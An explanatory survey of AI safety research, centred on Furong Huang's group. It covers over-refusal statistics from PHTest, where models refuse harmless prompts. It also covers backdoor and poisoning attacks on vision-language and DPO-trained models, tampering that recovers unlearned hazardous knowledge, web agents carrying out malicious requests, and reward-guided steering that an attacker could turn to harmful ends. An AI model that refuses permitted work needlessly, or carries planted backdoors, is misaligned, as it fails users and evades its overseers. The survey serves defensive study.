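Like a filter that flags one ordinary prompt in ten, a language model gets in the way of harmless users when it refuses a question about killing mosquitoes because it contains the word "kill". XSTest, the first test suite for such refusals, has 250 hand-written safe prompts, according to *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025). *Automatic Pseudo-Harmful Prompt Generation for Evaluating False Refusals in Large Language Models* (An, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) introduced PHTest, a much larger suite with 3,260 prompts.

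The team adapted AutoDAN to search for harmless requests that a model tends to refuse, and ran it on three open models. They used GPT-4 to remove incoherent prompts, then labelled the rest by hand and discarded the harmful ones. Of the remaining prompts, 2,069 were clearly harmless and 1,191 were controversial, meaning that people could disagree about them or that the user might have bad intentions. Refusing a controversial prompt may be a deliberate choice by the developer, so a test that mixed the two groups would treat a cautious policy as the same error as refusing a harmless prompt.

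An and colleagues tested 20 models and used GPT-4 to classify each response as a full refusal, a partial refusal or an answer. The table shows some of the refusal rates.

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Controversial prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.1 | 70% | 87% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 34% | 62% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 21% | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27% | 45% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6% | 5% |

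Claude 3 Sonnet refused half as many of PHTest's harmless prompts as Claude 2.1 did, with a smaller improvement on controversial ones. On XSTest, it had seemed no better than Claude 2.1. An and colleagues conclude that the newer model was better at recognising harmless requests, while its developer remained cautious about disputed ones. Gemini 1.5 Pro, however, refused more than its predecessor.

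A model could resist every jailbreak by refusing everything, so the team compared these rates with the models' results on HarmBench, a benchmark of jailbreak attacks. No model was clearly best on both measures. Claude 2.1 resisted attacks best but refused the most harmless prompts. Larger models tended to refuse less, but some, such as Llama 3.1 70B, were also easier to jailbreak than smaller ones.

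The team then tested four jailbreak defences. Circuit Breakers and Defensive Prompt Patch considerably increased needless refusals, while Robust Prompt Optimization left the rate about the same. Developers usually check such defences for side effects with ordinary conversation, mathematics or coding, which rarely trigger refusals. An and colleagues therefore recommend testing every defence on prompts like those in PHTest.

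The percentages, such as Claude 2.1's 70 percent refusal rate, do not describe everyday use, because the team selected prompts that were likely to cause refusals. The three models used in the search came from the Llama and Mistral families, which may make those families look worse than others. Independent tests with OR-Bench, a separate set of 80,000 prompts, showed a similar trade-off.

It is still unclear whether the trade-off is unavoidable. An and colleagues suggest that developers may simply train models on too few harmless requests that sound harmful. Consistent with this, they found that the probability Llama 2 assigned to refusing XSTest prompts separated harmless from harmful ones with an AUROC of 0.79. The model could partly tell them apart, even though it often refused both.

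### Poisoned training data

Data poisoning, which plants harmful examples in a model's training data, can affect people who use the model normally, whereas a jailbreak mainly serves someone who sets out to misuse it. *Shadowcast* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this on vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The poisoned examples looked normal to a human reader, with captions that matched their pictures.

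The clean training set contained 3,500 image descriptions. With 30 poisoned examples, attacks meant to make the model misidentify an image succeeded more than 60 percent of the time. With more than 50, or about 1.4 percent of the data, the model identified Donald Trump as Joe Biden in over 95 percent of test images and mistook a check-engine light for a low-fuel light in over 80 percent. Other attacks made the model describe junk food as nutritious or video games as good for physical health.

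The poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on two standard benchmarks, so routine testing would probably miss the problem. The poisoning also worked on a model the attacker could not examine, though usually less well. Xu and colleagues did not test dedicated defences. They also used only one small training set, so the results do not show whether an attacker would need more examples to poison a larger one.

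Even without poisoning, the model described video games as good for physical health for about half of the test images. In *Mementos*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) studied hallucination, in which a model describes things an image does not show. They gave nine models, including GPT-4V and Gemini, image sequences from a collection of 4,761 and compared the models' descriptions with human ones. The models invented or misread actions more often than objects. In one case, GPT-4V described two men in a mock fight on some steps, where the human annotator saw three men talking as one of them climbed the stairs.

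Language models also learn from people's choices between pairs of answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns to predict these choices, and the language model then trains to earn high scores from it, often with the PPO algorithm. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the choices directly, without a separate reward model. *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) found that poisoning 0.5 percent of the choices, about 212 of 42,537, was enough to create a backdoor in a model trained with DPO. A backdoor is harmful behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a hidden trigger. Earlier research on PPO had reported a minimum of about 4 percent, or 1,700 choices.

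These figures overstate the difference between the two training methods. The lower one is for an attacker who knows the model well enough to pick the most influential examples. When the team chose examples at random, it also had to poison about 4 percent of the data to have a similar effect on DPO. GPT-4 rated the resulting Llama 2 model 3.43 on a five-point scale of harmfulness, compared with 3.42 when the team poisoned 0.5 percent of the data using well-chosen examples. However, the earlier research found that careful selection did not help against PPO, so DPO may still be more exposed to a well-informed attacker.

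Poisoning without a trigger was much harder. Even well-chosen examples had to make up 25 percent of the data to match the effect of 50 percent chosen at random. Pathmanathan and colleagues also found that models were less vulnerable when training kept them closer to their original behaviour. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) describes other studies in which small amounts of poisoned preference data weakened a model's safety. One found that larger models were not inherently more resistant.

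### Rare groups and suspicious data

Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Like Oil and Water* that defending against poisoned data by removing suspicious-looking training examples can harm rare groups, and that methods designed to protect rare groups can help an attacker.

One test used Waterbirds, a set of photographs in which most water birds appear over water and most land birds over land. A model can learn to rely on the background and still do well on average, while failing on water birds photographed on land. One way to correct this is to train a first model, find the examples it gets wrong, and give them more weight when training a second. Many poisoning defences detect similarly unusual examples and delete them. A genuine photograph of a water bird on land and a mislabelled image planted by an attacker are both unusual, so the first method tends to give both more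 weight and the defences tend to delete both.

Just Train Twice, a method that protects rare groups, gave extra weight to 98.5 percent of the poisoned images in one Waterbirds test. It also gave extra weight to 94.6 percent of the genuine images in the rarest group, but only 5 percent of images in the common groups. On CelebA, a set of face photographs, the attack succeeded 97.7 percent of the time. That fell to 0.3 percent when the researchers kept the poisoned images out of the group that received extra weight. The same change reduced the attack's success rate on Waterbirds from 20.4 to 0.5 percent.

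The team then tested EPIc, a defence that removes unusual examples. On CelebA it blocked almost every attack, but accuracy on the worst-served group was 41 percent, compared with 55 percent when the researchers stopped EPIc from removing rare examples. Overall accuracy stayed at 94 percent. If a group makes up 1 percent of the test images, a 14-point fall in its accuracy lowers overall accuracy by only 0.14 points.

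Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, a method based on training loss cannot separate the two. Loss is high when a model gives a low probability to an example's label. Let $\mu_c$ be the average probability for a genuine group and $\mu_p$ the lower average for the poisoned examples, and suppose both vary by the same standard deviation $\sigma$. A poisoned example then has a higher loss than a genuine one with probability greater than $1-\epsilon$ if

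$$\sigma\le\frac{\mu_c-\mu_p}{2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\epsilon}}-1}$$

For example, if the averages are 0.5 and 0.1 and $\sigma$ is at most 0.046, the poisoned example has the higher loss at least 90 percent of the time. Any cutoff low enough to include the rare group will then also include most of the poisoned examples. The proof assumes two classes and an attacker who mislabels examples from the group that is easiest for the model.

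Combining the two kinds of method did not solve the problem, because a strict defence removed the rare examples before the other method could give them more weight, and a lenient one left in too much poisoned data. The team suggests comparing the training data with a clean reference set that represents every group, though such a set may be hard to collect. These experiments used image classifiers, so they do not show how strong the conflict would be for language models.

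### Tampering with the model itself

Testing a model with prompts can reveal harmful behaviour but cannot prove that none remains, because no one can try every prompt. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also change it. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), Che, Casper and colleagues therefore tested models by altering their weights or internal activations as well as their prompts. Huang was a coauthor, along with researchers from the UK AI Security Institute.

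The main experiment tested unlearning, which tries to remove particular knowledge from a trained model. The team used eight methods to remove hazardous biology knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and saved versions from different stages of training to obtain 65 models. It then applied five prompt attacks and six kinds of tampering. The table shows accuracy on a multiple-choice test of the unwanted knowledge, on which guessing would score about 25 percent.

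| Unlearning method | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation Rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Random Misdirection for Unlearning | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Tamper Attack Resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Representation Rerouting mainly hid the knowledge. In tests that used only prompts, the model seemed to have lost nearly all of it, but tampering recovered most of it. Sixteen steps of fine-tuning, or further training on a small set of examples, were enough to undo every method that preserved the model's usefulness. Tamper Attack Resistance held up better, but the model lost much of its fluency and scored 1.2 out of 10 on a conversation test, compared with 7.8 for the original.

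Tampering also helped to predict the results of prompt attacks. The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. The UK institute then ran a prompt attack whose details it kept from the other researchers, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65. An evaluator can therefore use fine-tuning as a cautious estimate of what prompts might extract, although the five exceptions show that prompts can sometimes extract more.

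Adding tampering results to a statistical model with four predictors raised the correlation between the predicted and actual results of worst-case prompt attacks from 0.77 to 0.83. Three patterns accounted for 89 percent of the variation in success across all 11 attacks, which suggests that different attacks exploit related weaknesses.

All 65 models started from the same Llama model, and many were stages of a single training run, so the evidence is narrower than it may seem. In a separate jailbreak experiment with nine models, fine-tuning again tended to work better than prompts, but Che and colleagues found no clear correlation between the two. For an open-weight model, the tampering result directly measures a real risk. For a model that users can only reach through prompts, it may greatly overstate the danger, as the gap between 28 and 66 percent for Representation Rerouting shows. In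 a talk on the work, *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks*, Casper (2025) nevertheless argues that resistance to tampering should be a priority for both kinds of model.

### Measuring resistance in 2026

The experiments from Huang's group used models released in 2023 and 2024, so their success rates do not show how easily someone could jailbreak a current model. Newer results are also hard to compare. *TamperBench* (2026) notes that there is no standard way to evaluate resistance to tampering, since studies use different data, measures and attack settings. It provides a common set of attacks and adjusts their settings for each model, so that a model does not look safe merely because the attacks were poorly configured. It also checks whether the model remains useful, which would expose a defence that works by damaging the model.

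Jailbreak studies have a similar problem with scoring. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six automatic judges with human labels. One test contained 330 responses from GPT-4o mini, none of them outright refusals, of which people had labelled 73 as successful jailbreaks. Mu's figures imply that the judge from JailbreakBench, a widely used benchmark, counted about 85 successes, of which 30 were wrong, and missed 18 real ones. JADES, the most accurate judge, counted about 77, with 10 wrong and 6 missed. Because the two kinds of error partly cancel out, each total is closer to the human count than the number of errors would suggest. JADES breaks each harmful request into smaller questions and scores how well the response answers them, which is a much stricter test than checking whether the response opens with an apology.

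An attack's success rate is also a weak indicator of how useful it is for improving a model. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment*, ranked ten kinds of attack by how often they broke an undefended Llama-3-8B, and again by how much they improved its safety when used to build a defence. The rank correlation was only 0.215, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Role-play attacks never succeeded against the undefended model but were the second most useful for defence, while the most successful attack was seventh. The exact correlation is uncertain because the study covered only ten attacks, one small model and one type of defence, but the examples are a good reason to include currently unsuccessful attacks in safety data.

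## Aligning models while they run, and Huang's views on reliable AI, from 2024

Huang and her collaborators have pointed to two weaknesses in RLHF. A single reward model cannot represent the preferences of people who disagree, and a trained model cannot adjust to a new user or a new kind of attack. Much of the group's work since 2024 has therefore dealt with test-time alignment, which steers a language model while it generates text and leaves its weights unchanged.

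### People who disagree

A reward model gives each answer a score $r$. Standard RLHF assumes that the difference between two scores determines how often people prefer one answer to the other:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2)=\frac{e^{r(y_1)}}{e^{r(y_1)}+e^{r(y_2)}}$$

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, showed that when several groups choose between answers, the model that best fits their choices reproduces the groups' average, weighted by size. Suppose 80 percent of users choose a long, cheerful answer over a short, neutral one nine times in ten, while the other 20 percent choose the short one just as often. Overall, people choose the long answer 74 percent of the time. The model therefore scores it higher for everyone, and training pushes the language model towards long answers even for users who dislike them. The team also proved a lower limit on how much less reward a group gets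 than it would from a model tailored to it. This limit is higher for smaller groups and those with more distinctive preferences.

In one experiment, GPT-4 simulated two groups of users with different tastes. When the groups were equal in size, a reward model predicted one group's choices with 67 percent accuracy and the other's with 70 percent. When one group was ten times as large, accuracy was 72 percent for the majority and 42 percent for the minority, which is worse than guessing. Overall accuracy, weighted by group size, would have been 69 percent in both cases, so it would not have revealed the low accuracy for the minority.

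MaxMin-RLHF begins by sorting the users. It assigns each user to whichever of several reward models best predicts that user's choices, retrains each model on its own users, and repeats. With 60 users from two groups, it had sorted everyone correctly after four rounds. The language model then trains towards

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{u}\ F_u(\pi)$$

where $F_u(\pi)$ is the average reward that group $u$ gets from policy $\pi$. As in ordinary RLHF, a penalty keeps the model close to its original behaviour. Each round of training improves the result for whichever group is worst off at the time. If one version of the model gave the two groups rewards of 10 and 2, and another gave them 7 and 6, an 80–20 average would favour the first version, by 8.4 to 6.8. MaxMin-RLHF would choose the second, because its worst-off group gets 6 instead of 2.

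The team tested MaxMin-RLHF on Tulu2-7B, an open language model, with three pairs of simulated groups. After ordinary RLHF with a ten-to-one majority, GPT-4, judging by the minority's preferences, favoured the trained model over the original only 45 to 46 percent of the time, so the minority would have been better off without the training. With MaxMin-RLHF, the figure was 56 to 60 percent, and the majority did no worse. Each comparison used only 50 questions, but the pattern was the same for all three pairs.

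The method has to compare rewards between groups, but people's choices do not determine how to make that comparison. Adding 5 points to every score in one group's reward model would leave all its predictions unchanged, but could change which group counts as worst off. A very small group with unusual tastes could also make the model worse for everyone else. All users still share one compromise model.

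Ordinary RLHF also tends to treat its training data as fixed, although the model produces the behaviour that people compare. *PARL* (2023) describes this as a two-level problem. The inner level finds the best policy for the current reward, and the outer level adjusts the reward to fit people's judgements of that policy's behaviour. Changing the reward therefore changes the behaviour people are judging. For example, comparisons of a robot's early falls give little guidance on which of two good walks is better. The PARL algorithm accounts for this dependence and outperformed earlier methods on robot control tasks. *SAIL* (2024) applies the idea to language models by adding new examples to DPO training. The model can write the responses, judge which is better, or do both, though judging its own answers may reinforce its mistakes. In one version, a separate reward model does the judging.

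### Estimating the value of the next token

In *Alignment on the Fly*, a talk for the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, Huang (2025) said she would like to align a model with 400 billion parameters but could afford to train one with 7 billion "if I'm lucky". Test-time alignment avoids retraining the large model by using a reward model to change its choice of each token.

An ordinary reward model learns to score complete answers, so it is poorly suited to scoring unfinished ones. An answer about treating burns that begins with "Butter" could continue with "is an old remedy that you should avoid" or "will help", so the first word alone doesn't show whether the answer is good. Some earlier methods scored the unfinished text anyway, which Huang called "not correct".

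What the decoder needs is the expected reward of the finished answer if the best possible model wrote the rest:

$$Q^*(s,z)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\rho^*}\left[r(s,z,\tau)\right]$$

Here $s$ is the prompt and the text so far, $z$ is a candidate token, and $\tau$ is a continuation by the ideal model $\rho^*$. Nobody has that model, so an earlier method, controlled decoding, used the original, unaligned model to write the continuations. This can undervalue a good token. Suppose token A leads to an average reward of 8 when a well-aligned model continues, but 3 when the unaligned model does. Token B leads to 5 either way. Controlled decoding would pick B, although A can lead to a better answer.

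Chakraborty, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *Transfer Q*, proposed completing the answer with an already aligned model, for example one trained with DPO. Their method, Transfer Q-star, completes the answer after each of ten candidate tokens and scores the results. It then multiplies each token's original probability by $e^{Q/\alpha}$, where $Q$ is the estimated value and a smaller $\alpha$ gives the reward more influence. If the aligned model was trained for a different reward, the method gives more weight to completions that the desired reward favours more strongly than the old one does.

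GPT-4 rated answers to 300 prompts in each of three set-ups. It judged Transfer Q-star at least as good as the DPO model in 70 to 77 percent of cases, and at least as good as controlled decoding in 65 to 67 percent. These figures count ties as successes, so two equally good methods would both score above 50 percent, and Transfer Q-star's lead is smaller than the percentages suggest. The team had to use an approximate version of controlled decoding because the original code was unavailable.

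The method is also slow. Huang said a 500-token answer took 14 hours. With ten candidates at each step and an average of 250 tokens left to write, such an answer requires generating about 1.25 million tokens, or 2,500 times as many as the user sees.

### GenARM

Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2025), in *GenARM*, removed the need for these completions by building a reward model that scores each token directly. It is itself a language model, and the reward for an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities it gives to the answer's tokens:

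$$r(x,y)=\sum_t \log \pi_r(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. Training uses the same preference data as an ordinary reward model, and raises the total for the preferred answer above the total for the rejected one. Nobody has to label individual tokens. To write an answer, GenARM combines the two models' probabilities:

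$$\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\propto \pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\;\pi_r(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})^{1/\beta}$$

A smaller $\beta$ gives the reward model more influence. Suppose a user makes a harmful request and the only candidates for the first token are "Sure" and "Sorry". The base model gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the reward model gives them 0.2 and 0.8. With $\beta=1$, the products are 0.14 and 0.24, so the chance of "Sorry" rises from 30 to 63 percent. With $\beta=0.5$, it rises to 87 percent.

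Each step now needs one prediction from each model, and the time for a 500-token answer fell from 14 hours to 20 seconds. Xu and colleagues also proved that a reward model of this form can, in principle, steer the base model to any distribution of answers that an ordinary reward model could produce under RLHF. The proof does not guarantee that training on limited data will find the right reward. Huang hoped that the restricted form might also reduce reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores without doing what people want.

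Huang said in her talk that GenARM matches alignment by training, and the same claim appears in the paper's abstract. The project page instead gives "90% of fine-tuned performance", without naming a test or measure. "Matches" is therefore the better description of the published result, though it applies only to the models and preferences in the paper's experiments.

A reward model with 7 billion parameters could also guide a base model with 70 billion, which avoids training the larger one. However, generating each answer requires running both models. The method also needs the base model's probabilities for each token, so it would not work through a service that returns only text. In related work on how abilities carry over from easier tasks to harder ones, the group helped create Easy2Hard-Bench (2024), a set of test problems with numerical difficulty ratings.

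GenARM can balance several aims, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, by using a separate reward model for each and letting the user set the weights. This is another way to handle the disagreement between users that MaxMin-RLHF addresses, because they no longer have to share one compromise. *PARM* (2025) addresses two drawbacks of this approach. Each extra reward model adds computation at run time, and separately trained models may combine in ways that do not fit the user's preferences. *UniARM* (2026) is a further attempt at a single reward model that covers several aims.

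### The case for defences that adapt

Huang also sees test-time alignment as a way to improve security. In the FAR.AI talk, she called generative AI safety a "cat-and-mouse game" and argued that developers should be able to "adapt on the fly" to new attacks, so that they don't have to make a model less useful to guard against attacks that may never come. *AegisLLM*, a paper from the same month by Cai, Shabihi and colleagues, including Huang, calls static defences "inherently insufficient" because attacks change so quickly.

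Another study from the group shows how a fixed defence can fail even when the attacker does nothing new. In *Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable Than Standalone LLMs?*, Chiang, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave malicious requests to a language model alone and to a web agent, which connects a model to software that operates a browser. The agent followed 46.6 percent of the requests, while the model alone followed none.

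The team identified three likely causes in the agent's design:

- The software puts the user's request into the system prompt, which normally holds the developer's instructions. It may also rephrase the request in milder terms.
- The model chooses one action at a time, such as clicking a button or filling in a field, and may not recognise the harmful plan that these steps add up to.
- The model receives a growing record of pages and past actions, and may eventually try something that it refused at first.

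Some agents objected to a request but still carried out part of it. Chiang and colleagues counted this as a "soft denial" on a five-level scale, whereas a simple search for refusal phrases, like that in the AutoDAN tests, could have counted it as safe. They also warned that an agent may recognise a mock-up website as fake and take more risks there, so the rate on real websites could differ.

These results support Huang's view that training alone is not enough, since a model's refusals did not carry over when its surroundings changed. They are weaker evidence that a defence must adapt, because some possible defences are fixed design changes, such as keeping the user's request out of the system prompt or making the agent write a full plan before it acts. Steering individual tokens might not help much, because each click can look harmless on its own.

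### AegisLLM

Huang assigned the web-agent and AegisLLM papers for the same week of a course in autumn 2025, according to the UMD Huang Lab schedule. AegisLLM adds checks around a model instead of changing its weights. An "orchestrator" sends requests it classifies as safe to a "responder", which answers them, and the rest to a "deflector", which refuses them. An "evaluator" then checks the answer and can send the request back. In one example, the orchestrator classified a question about how to visualise the stages of a cyberattack as safe. The evaluator flagged the answer for revealing too much, and the deflector refused the request on the second pass.

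Each role can use the same language model with different instructions. An optimiser improves these instructions by testing them on labelled examples and adding useful examples to the prompt. The table compares the result with other defences for Llama-3-8B. StrongREJECT measures how well jailbreaks work, and PHTest measures needless refusals.

| Defence | StrongREJECT score (lower is safer) | PHTest requests refused |
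|---|---|---|
| None | 0.078 | 7.1% |
| AegisLLM | 0.038 | 7.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.039 | 13.9% |
| Circuit Breakers | 0.022 | 50.9% |
| Self-Reminders | 0.015 | 55.7% |

AegisLLM halved the jailbreak score with almost no increase in needless refusals. Some other defences blocked more attacks but refused about half of the harmless requests. The comparison somewhat favours AegisLLM, because the team tuned its instructions on samples from the same two benchmarks.

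Cai and colleagues tested adaptation on the 15 attacks that worked best against the unprotected model. After seeing five examples of each of five attacks, AegisLLM refused 60.7 percent of requests across all 15. After seeing examples of all 15, it refused 73 percent, and needless refusals on PHTest rose to 10.3 percent. It clearly learned something that applied to unfamiliar attacks, but even with examples of all 15, more than a quarter of the requests still got past it. The system cannot adapt to a new attack until someone notices it and labels examples for the optimiser.

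The team also used AegisLLM to hide hazardous knowledge. On questions about biology, the system's accuracy fell from 70.8 to 25.4 percent, about the same as guessing. The deflector answers multiple-choice questions at random, so this result measures how well the system recognises forbidden topics. The model still contains the knowledge, and anyone with the weights can run the model without the checks. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, the system wrongly flagged 8.3 percent of questions as hazardous, and its accuracy fell from 63.1 to 58.4 percent.

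A safe request needs at least three model calls instead of one, and the user cannot see the answer until the evaluator has checked it. Huang also reports, in the abstract of her invited ICLR 2026 talk *Rethinking Test-Time Thinking*, that extra reasoning steps can make a model perform worse because its outputs become more variable.

Attackers can also use run-time steering. In the example with "Sure" and "Sorry", a reward model with the opposite preferences would raise the chance of "Sure" from 70 to 90 percent. An attacker could train a small reward model on harmful preferences and use it to guide a much larger model. This requires access to the larger model's token probabilities, and anyone with its weights could already remove safeguards by fine-tuning. The added danger is mainly that steering a very large model takes less compute than retraining it. Huang acknowledged the general problem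 in her FAR.AI talk, saying that attackers could exploit safety alignment itself.

Other researchers have since studied run-time defences for agents. A review, *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), found that 70 percent of 17 defence studies emphasised run-time control and 35 percent used several agents. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026) presents a system that examines its own failures and revises its defences, which could reduce the need for people to do this work. The paper's threat model includes attackers who contaminate an agent's memory. Any defence that learns from experience faces a similar risk, as does RLHF, which poisoned preference data can corrupt.

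### Predictable agents and robots

In an undated University of Maryland interview, Huang says people should be able to interpret AI models and anticipate their actions. She worries that someone could use advanced models to get into sensitive systems, and wants to prevent both misuse and unintended behaviour.

Huang's current interests include world models, by which she means models that predict what will happen if an agent takes a particular action. She wants them to learn from limited data. The term often refers instead to systems that generate images or video. Models of the kind Huang describes could make an agent safer if it rejected actions with harmful predicted results, although the protection would depend on how accurate the predictions were.

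Her ICLR abstract describes two related projects on visual reasoning. ThinkLite-VL selects the most informative training examples so that a model can improve with fewer labels. MORSE-500 uses software to generate test material to find weaknesses in a model's reasoning.

Huang's group used to work mostly online but now has a laboratory with robot arms, four-legged robots and mobile manipulators (robots that can move around and handle objects). In one project, a robot enters a building without a map and uses cameras and other sensors to build a picture of the interior. Such a robot could gather information in places too dangerous for people.
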